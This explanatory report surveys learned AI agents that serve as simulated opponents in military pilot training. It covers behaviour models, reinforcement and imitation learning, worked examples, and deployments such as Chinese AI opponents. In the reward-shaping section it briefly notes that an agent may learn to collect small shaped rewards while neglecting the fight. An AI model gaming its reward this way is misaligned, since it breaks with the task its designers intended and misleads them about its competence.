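# Learned AI agents as computer-generated forces in military training: behaviour, testing and oversight

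## What computer-generated forces are and why armed forces want them to learn

A computer-generated force (CGF) is a simulated aircraft, vehicle or unit controlled by software instead of a human player. Armed forces use CGFs mainly in training simulators, where they play enemies, teammates and bystanders. Petty, in *Automated Learning in Computer Generated Forces Systems*, includes tanks, aircraft and infantry among CGFs and allows for a human operator who assists the software. Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis on simulated air combat opponents, adds that a CGF should behave as a human would.

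A behaviour model is the program that produces an entity's behaviour. Toubman defines it as a mapping from what an entity observes to the actions it should perform, which covers both a page of if-then rules and a neural network. Behaviour models have nearly always been rules written by hand. Researchers now want computer-generated forces (CGFs) to learn their behaviour through practice, mostly for reasons that arise in ordinary simulator sessions.

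### Who takes part in a training session

Fighter pilots do a large part of their training in simulators with an instructor watching, according to *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023). *Design of simulation-based pilot training systems using machine learning agents* (Källström, Granlund and Heintz, 2022) distinguishes those who train from those who provide the training. Instructors are responsible for what the session should teach. Role-players act a part in the scenario, typically an enemy pilot, and scenario operators control parts of the simulated world from a console. By convention, the trainees' side is blue and the opposing side is red, and computer-generated forces can fly for either.

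Human role-players are good opponents, but *Modelling CGFs for tactical air-to-air combat training* (Roessingh, Rijken and colleagues, 2011), a paper from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, points out that these experts are expensive, learn little from a session designed for somebody else, and have other work to do. One compromise is the semi-automated force, which handles routine tasks on its own so that one person can control several entities. A full CGF needs no human controller, provided its behaviour is good enough.

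CGFs are also used alongside real aircraft. Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) training combines real aircraft (live), people in simulators (virtual) and CGFs (constructive) in one exercise. Källström and colleagues identified the limits of each from interviews with pilots who had worked as instructors. Live flying is the most realistic, but it is expensive, requires airspace and safety margins, and can reveal tactics to anyone watching. An air force also rarely owns the aircraft its enemy flies. Simulators remove most of the physical limits, but a crowded scenario needs many expensive cockpits and people to fill them, and ground simulators are poor at reproducing the g-forces that matter in close combat. Constructive entities need only computers, but the quality of their behaviour models limits the training.

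Air forces are still extending the mix of live and virtual aircraft in training. Singsit (2026) reports in *AETC links T-7A aircraft and simulators in first live-virtual flight test* that the US Air Force has made its first flight connecting a T-7A training jet to its ground-based simulators in an LVC exercise. In China, pilots on the ground control virtual J-20, J-16 and J-10C fighters that join real jets in the air, according to Halldale's *China Links Virtual and Real Fighter Training* (2026). Because people fly them, these virtual fighters are not CGFs.

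### How people write behaviour by hand

*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes the traditional method, in which developers interview experienced pilots, turn what they learn into a conceptual model, and code the model as a set of rules. In Toubman's account of the same process, a training specialist writes a specification for the new CGF, a subject matter expert refines it with knowledge of the real force, and a programmer implements it. All three then check the result together and send it back for correction.

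A short intercept illustrates what the programmer produces. Källström and colleagues analyse an engagement between a fighter guarding an area with three valuable sites and an approaching hostile aircraft. The defending pilot assesses the threat, commits to the fight, fires when the intruder comes within range and guides the missile until it no longer needs the aircraft's help. The intruder gets a missile warning and evades. In their version, people fly both aircraft. To have a CGF fly the defender, a programmer could write a finite-state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states and changes state only when a specified condition holds. A minimal version needs four states (the 40 km figure is invented for the example).

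| State | What the CGF does | What moves it to another state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Flies an oval over its area with the radar on | A hostile contact enters the area: go to Intercept |
| Intercept | Turns towards the contact and accelerates | Range drops below 40 km: go to Attack. Missile warning: go to Evade |
| Attack | Fires one missile and keeps the radar on the target | The missile no longer needs guidance: go to Patrol. Missile warning: go to Evade |
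| Evade | Turns away from the missile and dives | The warning stops: go to Patrol |

The table works against an intruder who flies straight in: the fighter turns, closes, shoots and defends itself. But it has no row for losing radar contact halfway through the intercept, or for running out of missiles, so a CGF with none left keeps closing on the intruder. Fixing each gap adds states and conditions, and the number of connections between them grows quickly.

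Roessingh and colleagues rank such models by how much they can do. The simplest CGFs follow a route of waypoints and barely react to anything. The four-state fighter above is a stimulus-response CGF, meaning that the same input always produces the same behaviour. A delayed-response CGF also has a memory, so it can keep intercepting an aircraft that has disappeared from view. The most advanced models have goals and expectations of their own. Such a CGF might break off a chase because it assumes that its target is low on fuel and about to go home.

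Behaviour trees, which became popular through video games, make large models easier to manage. The program runs through the tree from the root at every time step, and each node returns success, failure or "still running". Gorton and colleagues show an intercept that ends behind the other aircraft. The root runs several branches at once, two of which match the target's speed and altitude while another steers through a series of subgoals. Because every node returns its result in the same form, a designer can insert a new branch anywhere without changing the rest, but the knowledge in the tree is still written by hand.

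In 1997, synthetic pilots controlled by TacAir-Soar flew missions in a large US military exercise, which showed how much hand-written rules could do. The system's developers had encoded fighter pilots' expertise in thousands of rules on top of Soar, a general architecture for modelling human cognition.

### What is wrong with hand-written opponents

Scripted CGFs are predictable. Pilots interviewed by Källström and colleagues described behaviour that comes across as "scripted, static and predictable". A trainee who fires from 45 km at a CGF running the state machine above will see it drop its attack, turn its tail and dive, and will see the same thing the next day. *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training*, from Aptima, the company that led US Air Force experiments with AI opponents, describes trainees who learn to "game" such predictable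 CGFs. It also describes the opposite failure, in which a novice makes a mistake so odd that the script does not cover it.

As a result, Toubman argues, trainees start to play against the software instead of working on the lesson's objective, and they lose the benefits of variety, which studies of learning link to better cognitive and motor skills.

Another worry is that pilots will use tricks that work on a script in real combat, where an opponent may punish them. Aptima gives a related warning that training against opponents who are too easy leaves skills undeveloped, and that poor tactical skills can get pilots killed in operations. The argument is plausible, but neither Aptima nor Toubman measures how often pilots repeat habits from CGF training in the air. There is better evidence that pilots get bored with CGFs and exploit them in the simulator than that this causes harm outside it.

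Instructors make up for weak models with their own labour. Gorton and colleagues report that instructors have to control many aspects of the CGFs by hand to make sure that pilots get the training they need. An instructor who is moving red aircraft has less attention for the student. The manual work also undoes part of the saving, since CGFs were meant to run without an operator.

Building each new behaviour model is also slow. The steps have to happen in order, there are few specialists, and one absent expert can hold up the whole process. Much of what pilots know is hard to put into words, so developers tend to discover missing behaviour only in the final check, and then the work starts again. Meanwhile, tactics and equipment change. Toubman cites an estimate that developers reuse only 10 to 15 per cent of behaviour models. Instructors would like to adapt opponents themselves, but those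 who spoke to Källström and colleagues found the available tools too difficult, and if they call in simulator engineers, they have to wait.

Machine learning might, in principle, help with all of this. A program that generates behaviour models could produce more of them, faster and with more variety, and might keep adjusting them as trainees improve. The models would not necessarily make good training opponents, because an opponent can be strong without being useful for training.

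### Close and distant air combat

Most published work on learned CGFs concerns air combat, but land and naval forces need them too. *Are We Machine Learning Yet?* (van Oijen and Toubman, 2021) mentions soldiers setting up an ambush and a frigate escorting a civilian ship as tasks a CGF could learn. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025), from the US Marine Corps and the Naval Postgraduate School, combines learned and scripted agents in combat simulations.

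Air combat takes two forms that require quite different behaviour. Within visual range (WVR), pilots can see each other and fight with cannon and short-range missiles. This is the dogfight, a largely geometrical problem in which each pilot tries to get behind the other while trading speed against height. Gorton and colleagues put visual range at roughly 12 km on a clear day, depending on the size of the aircraft.

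Beyond visual range (BVR), pilots find each other by radar and other sensors and fire medium- or long-range missiles at aircraft they cannot see. Information matters as well as geometry. Pilots must decide when to use the radar, when to shoot, how to break an enemy's radar lock, and how to make an incoming missile use up its energy before it reaches them.

Air combat beyond visual range first occurred on a large scale in the Vietnam War. Better missiles and sensors have since made it the usual kind of air combat, so pilots can't practise most of what they need against an opponent that can only dogfight. Research has been slow to follow. Of the 24 groups of studies that Gorton and colleagues surveyed, 11 dealt only with combat within visual range, eight only with combat beyond it, and four with both. The gap remained in September 2026, when Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA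 Autonomy Challenge* described AI systems as routinely flying mock dogfights, with combat beyond visual range as the next step for the US military's research agency.

### The vocabulary of learning

Most learned CGFs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, here the software pilot. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: the aircraft's position, speed and fuel, its remaining missiles, and the enemy's range and bearing. In BVR combat the agent sees only part of the state, as a real pilot does. An *action* is something the agent can do next. In the air combat experiments of Roessingh and colleagues, agents could only go left, right or forward, or shoot. A more realistic agent sets turn, climb and throttle continuously and may also operate the radar.

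The *reward* is a number that the simulation returns after an action. A designer might give plus one for shooting down the enemy, minus one for being shot down, and smaller amounts for getting into a good position. The *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, and learning means changing the policy so that total reward goes up over many simulated fights. A trained policy is therefore a behaviour model in Toubman's sense, like the four-row table, but it is produced by training instead of written by hand.

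Van Oijen and Toubman write that programmers used to specify how to achieve a behaviour, and now specify what the behaviour should achieve. This is still difficult, because someone has to define good flying in numbers. Toubman notes that good air combat behaviour remains ill-defined, and that luck affects who wins a given fight. Learned behaviour can also be harder to read. An instructor can find a value such as 40 km in a state machine and change it, but three-quarters of the studies in Gorton and colleagues' survey store the policy in a neural network, where the reasons for an action are implicit in a large set of numerical weights.

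### Learned opponents in actual use

As of December 2026, there is little public evidence that training services routinely use learned CGFs, and much of what is labelled AI is not a learned CGF.

In 2021 van Oijen and Toubman reviewed the websites of nine commercial and government CGF packages. Six mentioned artificial intelligence, but none mentioned machine learning. They knew of one separate behaviour editor, SimBionic, with a built-in learning method. Product pages are a crude measure, and the review is five years old, but later descriptions are much the same. In *Modeling Air Combat Behavior for Simulation-Based Pilot Training*, Strand, Gorton and Bråthen (2025) still found that simulated entities often display simplified behaviour and that making them more realistic takes extensive manual work.

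In the Dutch project Smart Bandits, which ran from 2010 to 2013, Roessingh and colleagues experimented with learning agents and concluded that CGFs needed a mixture of cognitive modelling and machine learning. The product that now bears the name, NLR's *Smart Bandits AIR*, is an "artificial intelligence module" for enemy fighters. Instructors build those fighters in a graphical editor from hierarchical finite-state machines, which are state machines nested inside one another. NLR calls the result non-scripted, and it is surely more flexible than a fixed sequence of moves, but people design the behaviour. NLR mentions machine learning under ongoing development.

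Some training simulators labelled as AI do not simulate opponents. *Air Force expands training with EARL, an AI-enhanced simulator* (Fletcher, 2026) applies that label to the Experiential Air Refueling Lightweight simulator, a virtual reality device about the size of an exercise bike. *U.S. Air Force Uses Virtual Reality to Improve B-52 Air Refueling Training* (D'Urso, 2026) describes student bomber pilots using it to practise approaches to a tanker. The device seems to work. Halldale's *VR Air Refueling Training Spreads Across Air Force* reports that students reached proficiency with 1.7 fewer sorties on average, and that the device is going to eight wings and commands. But refuelling involves no adversary, so EARL's success has no bearing on whether learned opponents are ready.

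Top Aces, a company that plays the enemy in live air combat training, has an "autonomous constructive wingman". NextGen Defense describes it as AI-powered software that replicates adversary flight patterns and adds simulated aircraft to the company's real ones. These simulated opponents are CGFs in the full sense. It is unclear whether their behaviour is learned or scripted, since either method can replicate a flight pattern.

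Other work is at the research stage. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj and Schneider (2025) connected learned agents to VR-Forces, a widely used military simulation package, so that people can fly against them. An ITEC conference presentation, *Advancing air combat training, innovations in virtual simulation and red agent development* (2025), covers red CGFs that its developers tested against human pilots, with machine learning as a possible later addition. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has funded a four-year project, worth more than $5.2 million, to work out which AI adversary suits which trainee (Aptima, *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees*).

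The main counter-example comes from China. In 2021 the military newspaper PLA Daily reported that pilots of an air force brigade were training in simulators against an AI opponent that improved with experience. According to Janes, an experienced pilot, Fang Guoyu, could beat it at first but eventually could not. TWZ's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* adds, from the state-run Global Times, that the system had already been in use for "years" and gathered data from every session. If that is accurate, at least one Chinese brigade regularly trained against a learned opponent before any Western air force is known to have done so. But the story comes from state media with an interest in telling it, and Janes and TWZ were relaying the same report.

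## How agents learn air combat behaviour

A pilot can turn the wrong way at the start of an intercept and not suffer the consequences until four minutes later. By then the pilot has made hundreds of other decisions, most of them harmless, and it is not clear from the result of the fight which one was the mistake. Many of the methods in this field are designed to deal with that delay.

### One fighter against one opponent

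Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a series of decisions in which each one affects the situations that follow. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software* (Källström and Heintz, 2019) defines an MDP by five elements. The table gives an example of each for a fight between two aircraft, using invented numbers.

| Element | Meaning | In the fight |
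|---|---|---|
| States (S) | All situations that can occur | Position, heading, speed and height of both aircraft, fuel, missiles left, missiles in the air |
| Actions (A) | What the agent can do | Set turn, climb and throttle; fire |
| Transition function (T) | The probability of each next state, given the current state and action | Flight dynamics, the chance that a missile hits, and whatever the opponent does |
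| Reward (R) | A number after each step | +1 for a kill, −1 for being shot down, otherwise 0 |
| Discount factor (γ) | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count | 0.99 per step of one second |

The aim is to find the policy π that collects the most discounted reward on average:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t. The expectation E is an average over many fights, because missiles miss at random and opponents vary.

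The discount factor sets how much an agent values later rewards. At 0.99 per second, a kill one minute away is worth 55 per cent of an immediate one, and a kill five minutes away only 5 per cent. That may be fine for a dogfight. Beyond visual range, an exchange of missiles can take minutes, so the outcome counts for almost nothing when the agent chooses the opening moves that decide it. A designer would probably choose something like 0.999, at which a kill five minutes away is worth 74 per cent of an immediate one.

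In a Markov decision process (MDP), the transition function describes how the world responds to the agent's actions. It includes the opponent's behaviour as well as physical effects such as gravity and drag. An agent that trains against one scripted opponent therefore learns to solve one particular MDP, and that MDP changes if the opponent behaves differently.

Teng, Tan and Teow (2013), in *Adaptive computer-generated forces for simulator-based training*, ran into this with an agent that used Q-learning. The method estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After each step it moves the estimate towards what has just happened:

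$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the value of the new state s′. The step size α sets how much of the gap each update closes. Over many fights, the value of a win spreads backwards from the final shot to the moves that led up to it.

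Teng and colleagues took the agent's states and actions from the written doctrine behind an existing rule-based CGF, and loaded the same doctrine into its network as a starting point. This made learning quick. According to the summary by Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2016) in *Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour*, the agent won 93 per cent of fights against a scripted opponent after 120 episodes, but at its best won 40 per cent against trainee pilots and fewer than 10 per cent against experienced ones.

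The word "Markov" also implies that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A fighter that has lost radar contact doesn't have such a state, so researchers add memory to the network. Gorton and colleagues report that one group fed its network 30 variables from the current time step and the five before it, and that another measured a substantial gain from a memory layer, especially when the agent could observe little.

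### Dynamic scripting

Dynamic scripting relies on expert knowledge even more heavily than Teng's agent did, because the algorithm only learns which hand-written rules work well together and never invents a move. Pieter Spronck and colleagues designed it for video games, where developers rarely let characters learn because strange behaviour leads to bad reviews.

Experts first fill a rulebase with if-then rules, and each rule starts with the same weight. Before an encounter, the algorithm draws a fixed number of rules to form a script. The probability of drawing rule i is its weight divided by the total:

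$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The CGF then fights one encounter with that script, and a fitness function scores the result. The algorithm raises the weights of the rules that were active if the result was good and lowers them if it was bad. Gorton and colleagues add that the algorithm keeps the total weight constant, so any weight that some rules gain comes from the others.

Suppose a rulebase has four rules and a script holds two of them. The numbers are invented. Each percentage is a rule's chance of being drawn first.

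| Rule | Start | After encounter 1 (won) | After encounter 2 (lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: radar locked and range under 40 km, so fire | 50 (25%) | 80 (40%) | 70 (35%) |
| B: radar locked and range under 25 km, so fire | 50 (25%) | 20 (10%) | 30 (15%) |
| C: missile approaching, so turn away and dive | 50 (25%) | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) |
| D: enemy radar detected, so fly at right angles to it | 50 (25%) | 80 (40%) | 90 (45%) |

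For encounter 1, the algorithm draws rules A and D, and the fighter wins. A and D each gain 30 points, taken equally from B and C. For encounter 2, it happens to draw A and C, and the fighter loses. A and C each lose 10 points, which go to B and D.

Rule D has now gained weight from an encounter in which it played no part. Rule C's weight is close to zero, although turning away from missiles is obviously sensible and may have helped the fighter survive longer. Two encounters are too few to separate a rule's effect from chance. The method depends on chance effects cancelling out over many encounters, and on penalties small enough for a rule to regain weight.

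Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Air-to-Air Combat Behavior Through Transparent Machine Learning*, tried this with two learning fighters against one scripted defender. Each learner had 31 rules with a starting weight of 50, and each script contained six of them plus some default rules. The fitness f was at most 0.5 for a loss and at least 0.75 for a win, with a bonus for winning fast and saving missiles. The change in weight was

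$$\Delta w = \max\left(50\,(2f-1),\; -25\right)$$

so the best possible win added 50 points and the worst loss took away 25.

The defender switched between six tactics, picking a new one at random whenever it lost. The learners' performance levelled off after about 100 encounters, and from then on they won 53 per cent of the time, or 63 per cent if they could also learn to send each other messages. The rule they came to favour most was to fly at right angles to the enemy's radar to avoid detection. Its weight in the lead aircraft rose from 50 to 387. An instructor can see this preference directly in the rulebase. The learners favoured this cautious rule because an encounter counted as lost if the defender hit even one of the pair.

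When dynamic scripting selects rules freely, the resulting script may have no rule for an essential phase of the fight. In 2016 Toubman and colleagues therefore combined dynamic scripting with the finite-state machines that Dutch instructors were already using. They split an operational tactic into ten states, wrote eight alternative versions of selected states, and had the algorithm choose one version of each. Fifty encounters of two against two took about three and a half hours.

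The adaptive pair won about 55 per cent of encounters against the tactic its rules came from, compared with 46 per cent for a pair that didn't adapt. The paper also points to peaks of 80 per cent at encounters 12, 37 and 41. These probably mean little, because each point is an average of ten repetitions, and a team with a true win rate of 55 per cent will win at least eight out of ten about 10 per cent of the time.

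The result against a tactic written to beat the agents is more convincing. The non-adaptive pair won 13 per cent of encounters. The adaptive pair won about 50 per cent at first, stayed near 80 per cent from encounter 28 to 42, and then fell back to 50 per cent. Toubman and colleagues attribute the drop to random factors in the simulator and suggest storing successful tactics so that the algorithm can return to them.

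### Actor-critic methods and proximal policy optimisation

A few dozen rules cannot set an aircraft's turn, climb and throttle smoothly several times a second. Most researchers use a neural network for that, and a network has far more values to adjust than a set of rules. Several surveyed groups chose a network with two hidden layers of 256 nodes, which has 65,536 weights between those two layers alone.

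Actor-critic methods train two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value V(s) of a state, meaning the discounted reward to expect from there on. The critic makes it possible to judge an action immediately, without waiting for the end of the fight, by comparing the situation before and after it:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic values the current position at 0.3. The agent breaks left, and the critic values the new position at 0.5. With γ at 0.99, the advantage A is about +0.2, so training makes a left break more likely in that position. The critic's estimates are poor at first and improve as it trains on the same fights as the actor.

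Reinforcement learning is vulnerable to oversized updates because the agent produces its own training data by flying. If one such update teaches it to dive into the ground, its next thousand fights will consist of dives into the ground, which contain very little from which it could relearn dogfighting. In ordinary machine learning, a bad update does limited damage because the training data stay the same.

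Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits the size of the step. It compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

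The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearer endpoint. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the old policy broke left in 20 per cent of cases. If breaking left turned out well, raising its probability increases the objective only up to 24 per cent. If it turned out badly, lowering its probability increases the objective only down to 16 per cent. The minimum in the formula prevents clipping from hiding a change in the wrong direction, so the algorithm can still correct it.

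PPO's clipping removes the incentive for the policy to change beyond set limits but does not enforce them, and policies do drift past them. It still makes learning stable enough that, as Källström and Heintz note, the algorithm can update the network several times from one batch of fights. PPO implementations usually also reward the policy for keeping some randomness, so that it keeps trying different actions.

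Agents still need enormous amounts of data to learn. *A Comparison of Behavior Cloning Methods in Developing Interactive Opposing-Force Agents* reports that deep reinforcement learning in many cases needs centuries' worth of training data. In TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, an executive at the AI company Helsing estimates that its agent Centaur flew the equivalent of about 50 pilot-years in a few hours of computing. A fast simulator makes it practical to generate this much experience, but simulated experience is no use for adapting to one trainee in an afternoon, when the trainee might fly ten engagements.

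### Making the reward easier to find

An untrained agent moves its controls more or less at random, which almost never leads to a kill. If it is rewarded only for kills, it therefore has almost nothing to learn from. Källström and Heintz illustrate the problem with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player gets no reward until they collect a key in the first room. A standard deep Q-learning agent struggles even to leave that room.

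Reward shaping adds smaller rewards during the fight for things like getting behind the enemy or keeping a safe height. Some of the surveyed groups write doctrine into these rewards. Shaping makes learning faster, but it means the designer is partly telling the agent how to fight, and an agent may learn to collect the small rewards while neglecting the fight. Designers must also decide how to weigh winning against fuel, exposure and risk, which some researchers handle by keeping a separate reward for each objective.

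Curriculum learning makes the early tasks easier without changing the reward. Gorton and colleagues found three versions. One group started the agent in a favourable position and gradually removed the advantage, two added more opponents, and one made the opponents more competitive. Self-play has a similar effect without a designer scheduling the difficulty, because the agent fights copies or earlier versions of itself and its opponents improve as it does.

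Gorton and colleagues doubt a popular curriculum in which agents learn dogfighting early, as student pilots do. They think it could be a large detour for agents meant to fight beyond visual range.

In a hierarchical policy, an upper policy uses the current state to select a subtask, such as attack or defend, and a lower policy for that subtask controls the aircraft. If the aircraft needs a control input every second and the upper policy decides every ten seconds, a five-minute fight contains 300 control decisions but only 30 tactical ones. Having only 30 decisions to examine makes it much easier to work out which one lost the fight.

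Every upper policy in the survey chooses between at least one aggressive and one defensive subtask. Some also select the target, and two groups trained a separate lower policy for reaching the position behind the enemy. One design has an upper policy with 14 outputs corresponding to basic fighter manoeuvres. Dividing behaviour into subtasks also helps people who work with the agent, because an instructor can understand "it has switched to defence" without being able to interpret the control network. Källström's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Improved Utility of Simulation-Based Training*, finds that hierarchy can make learning more efficient while supporting behaviour that follows doctrine. The levels need not all be learned, as Black and Darken's hybrid of learned and scripted agents illustrates.

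### Learning from pilots

Imitation learning trains agents on demonstrations, without a reward. Realistic flying often means following a particular air force's tactics and procedures, which can be easier for a pilot to demonstrate than for a programmer to express as numbers.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form. Researchers record a set D of states along with the action π*(s) that the expert took in each, and fit a policy that differs from the expert as little as possible:

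$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{s \in D} L\left(\pi(s),\, \pi^*(s)\right)$$

The loss function L measures the difference between two actions. This is ordinary supervised learning, the method also used to train networks to label photographs. *Reinforcement Learning based Air Combat Maneuver Generation* (2022) traces this approach to ALVINN, a vehicle that learned to steer from sensor data in 1989.

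Unlike a network that mislabels a photograph, a cloned pilot changes its own next input when it makes an error. If it banks slightly too far, it is in a slightly different situation one second later, perhaps one that the expert never got into because the expert did not make that mistake. In that case the cloned pilot has no example to follow, so its next error is likely to be bigger.

For example, a policy that makes one decision per second, errs once in 10,000 decisions and never recovers would spend an average of 18 seconds off course in a ten-minute flight. In a twenty-minute flight, the average would be 69 seconds, nearly four times as long. If the policy recovered from each error within a second, the averages would be about 0.06 and 0.12 seconds. Real policies fall between these two extremes, and a very large set of demonstrations reduces the risk.

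DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) collects the missing examples. The cloned policy flies and drifts into situations that its own errors produce. The expert then states what they would have done in each one. Researchers add these answers to the data, retrain the policy, and repeat the procedure. The policy thus learns how to recover as well as how to fly correctly. However, the method needs more of the expert's time, which was already scarce, and it is awkward for a pilot to give the right stick movement for a situation that somebody else has got into.

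Viktor Sandström tested plain cloning at the Swedish defence research agency FOI for his master's thesis, *On the Efficiency of Transfer Learning in a Fighter Pilot Behavior Modelling Context*. *Deep learning with limited data* (Luotsinen, Kamrani and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment. A person used a joystick to fly a simulated fighter around five waypoints, 15 km apart, in the military simulator VBS3. A three-layer network learned to copy the person's control inputs using data on navigation, orientation and rates of change. A waypoint counted as reached if the aircraft passed within 250 metres of it, so a steady heading error of one degree was enough to miss.

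Sandström tested whether a policy trained to fly one aircraft needs less data to learn another. Sandström trained one policy on a simulated Gripen, then retrained it on recordings from an F-22 model that handled quite differently. A second policy learned from the F-22 recordings alone. Each policy then flew three laps, or fifteen waypoints.

| Share of the F-22 data used | Waypoints reached, F-22 data only | Waypoints reached, trained on the Gripen first |
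|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 9 |
| 50% | 4 | 9 |
| 75% | 7 | 15 |
| 100% | 15 | 15 |

Luotsinen and colleagues conclude that pre-training reduced the data needed by about a quarter. With the full data set, the pre-trained policy also passed the waypoints almost as closely as the human had, while the policy without pre-training passed them at more than twice the human's distance, though they warn that this measure varied a lot. Each policy flew only three laps, so I would not rely on the exact saving. It is believable that pre-training saves some data, which matters for training centres that have plenty of data from a cheap simulator and little from an expensive one. The study demonstrates that a network can copy a person's flying around a fixed course when not under fire, which is very different from copying how a pilot fights.

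Other researchers generate more training data from the recordings they have. *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (2024) starts from a small number of expert manoeuvres supplied by the Turkish aerospace industry. The researchers extracted the roll, pitch and yaw rates and had a conventional flight controller reproduce them from many different starting conditions, which gave 39,480 samples. They then combined cloning with reinforcement learning. The two methods complement each other because cloning spares the agent the initial period of random actions, and reinforcement learning gives it practice in situations that no pilot recorded.

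Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function that would explain an expert's choices, then uses it to train an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning. This can be useful when the agent flies a different aircraft from the expert, because the same goals may require different stick movements.

### Evolving behaviour

Evolutionary algorithms work with a population of policies. Each policy fights and a fitness function scores it. The algorithm then combines parts of the best policies, with some random mutation, to form the next generation. The method doesn't depend on how a policy works inside, so it can evolve state machines or behaviour trees as readily as neural networks.

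Learning this way takes many simulated fights. Toubman and colleagues cite one study that needed about 100,000 simulations to converge. In *Imitation learning for modelling air combat behaviour*, the Norwegian defence research establishment FFI used evolution to imitate demonstrated behaviour. It evolved a population of behaviour transition networks, which are graphs of actions linked by conditions. The algorithm produced graphs that resembled the demonstrations, but it took up to 44 hours of computing, equivalent to 92 days of flight, because the military simulator could not run fast and still give reliable data. FFI concluded that machine learning needed a simple, fast air combat simulation instead.

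### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data it needs | Readability of the result | Control over style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic scripting | Tens to hundreds of encounters, plus hand-written rules | High: a list of if-then rules | Strong, since the agent can only use rules that experts wrote |
| Deep reinforcement learning, such as PPO | Often years of simulated flight | Low, somewhat better with a hierarchy | Indirect, through the reward and the opponents |
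| Behaviour cloning | Recordings of skilled pilots | Low if the policy is a neural network | Strong near the recorded situations, weak elsewhere |
| Evolutionary algorithms | Thousands of simulated fights or more | High for graphs and trees, low for networks | Through the fitness function and the permitted building blocks |

These entries give only orders of magnitude. The studies use different simulators, opponents and definitions of winning, so nobody can rank the methods by their published win rates.

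Judging by the table, machine learning changes the experts' work more than it reduces it. Someone who understands air combat still has to provide the rules, recordings or carefully designed rewards that control an agent's style. Dynamic scripting looks best suited to an instructor who wants an opponent to adapt between sessions and wants to check what it has learned. However, the opponent will never fly a manoeuvre that no expert thought of, and surprise was one of the main reasons for wanting learned opponents. Deep reinforcement learning can produce surprising manoeuvres, but it can also produce unwanted behaviour.

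### The field in 2024 and since

Researchers have mostly chosen deep reinforcement learning. Of the 24 groups of studies in the survey by Gorton and colleagues, 19 used some form of reinforcement learning, three used evolutionary algorithms and two used imitation. Seven used PPO and only two used dynamic scripting. Thirteen named training as an application, so the preference for networks that are hard to interpret is not limited to people building autonomous aircraft.

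The groups used a range of methods, but their agents covered a narrow range of behaviour. Two-thirds of the groups trained a single agent. Half included weapons, and only a few let the agent decide when to use radar or countermeasures. No more than three of the 24 groups used the same simulation system, and many systems were custom-built, which makes the results hard to compare. Gorton and colleagues recommended more work on combat beyond visual range, cooperation between agents, hierarchical policies and common standards.

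The follow-up survey by Strand and colleagues in 2025 makes the same four recommendations, but now puts standards and collaboration first and combat beyond visual range last. It still lists the reliable use of weapons and sensors as an unsolved problem. Individual projects have progressed, however. The 2024 survey describes agents from Selmonaj and Schneider's Swiss group that fought in two dimensions. By 2025, the group had agents with distinct combat behaviours fighting people in three dimensions.

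Military plans for AI agents go well beyond single aircraft. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the US Air Force is looking for agents that can represent "every entity" in a wargame and play against each other, against people or alongside them. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, suggests building personas of commanders and operators to bring the fog of war into the game. These are intentions, and they concern wargames, which test plans and concepts, rather than the simulators used to train pilots.

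Commander personas would be difficult to produce with any of the methods above. Language models are an obvious candidate, and researchers have begun using them to direct trained agents. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), a language model receives the state of a combat game every five seconds and picks a strategy for a squad of five agents. The strategy is an extra input to a policy that all five agents share, which was trained beforehand with PPO. If the strategy is to encircle the target, the policy spreads the squad around it. The experiment tests whether the squad is more adaptive with the language model than without it.

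This design is a hierarchical policy with a language model as the upper level. It still needs a lower level because a fighter flying at 250 metres per second covers 1.25 km in the five seconds between orders. The language model could order the fighter to defend, but a trained policy or a script would have to fly the turn.

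## Why an agent that wins may be a poor training opponent

In air combat research, an agent's reward nearly always depends on kills, losses, position and perhaps fuel, and not on the trainee's progress. An agent that shoots down the same student ten times in a row, each time within twenty seconds, earns the maximum reward, even though the student may have learned little.

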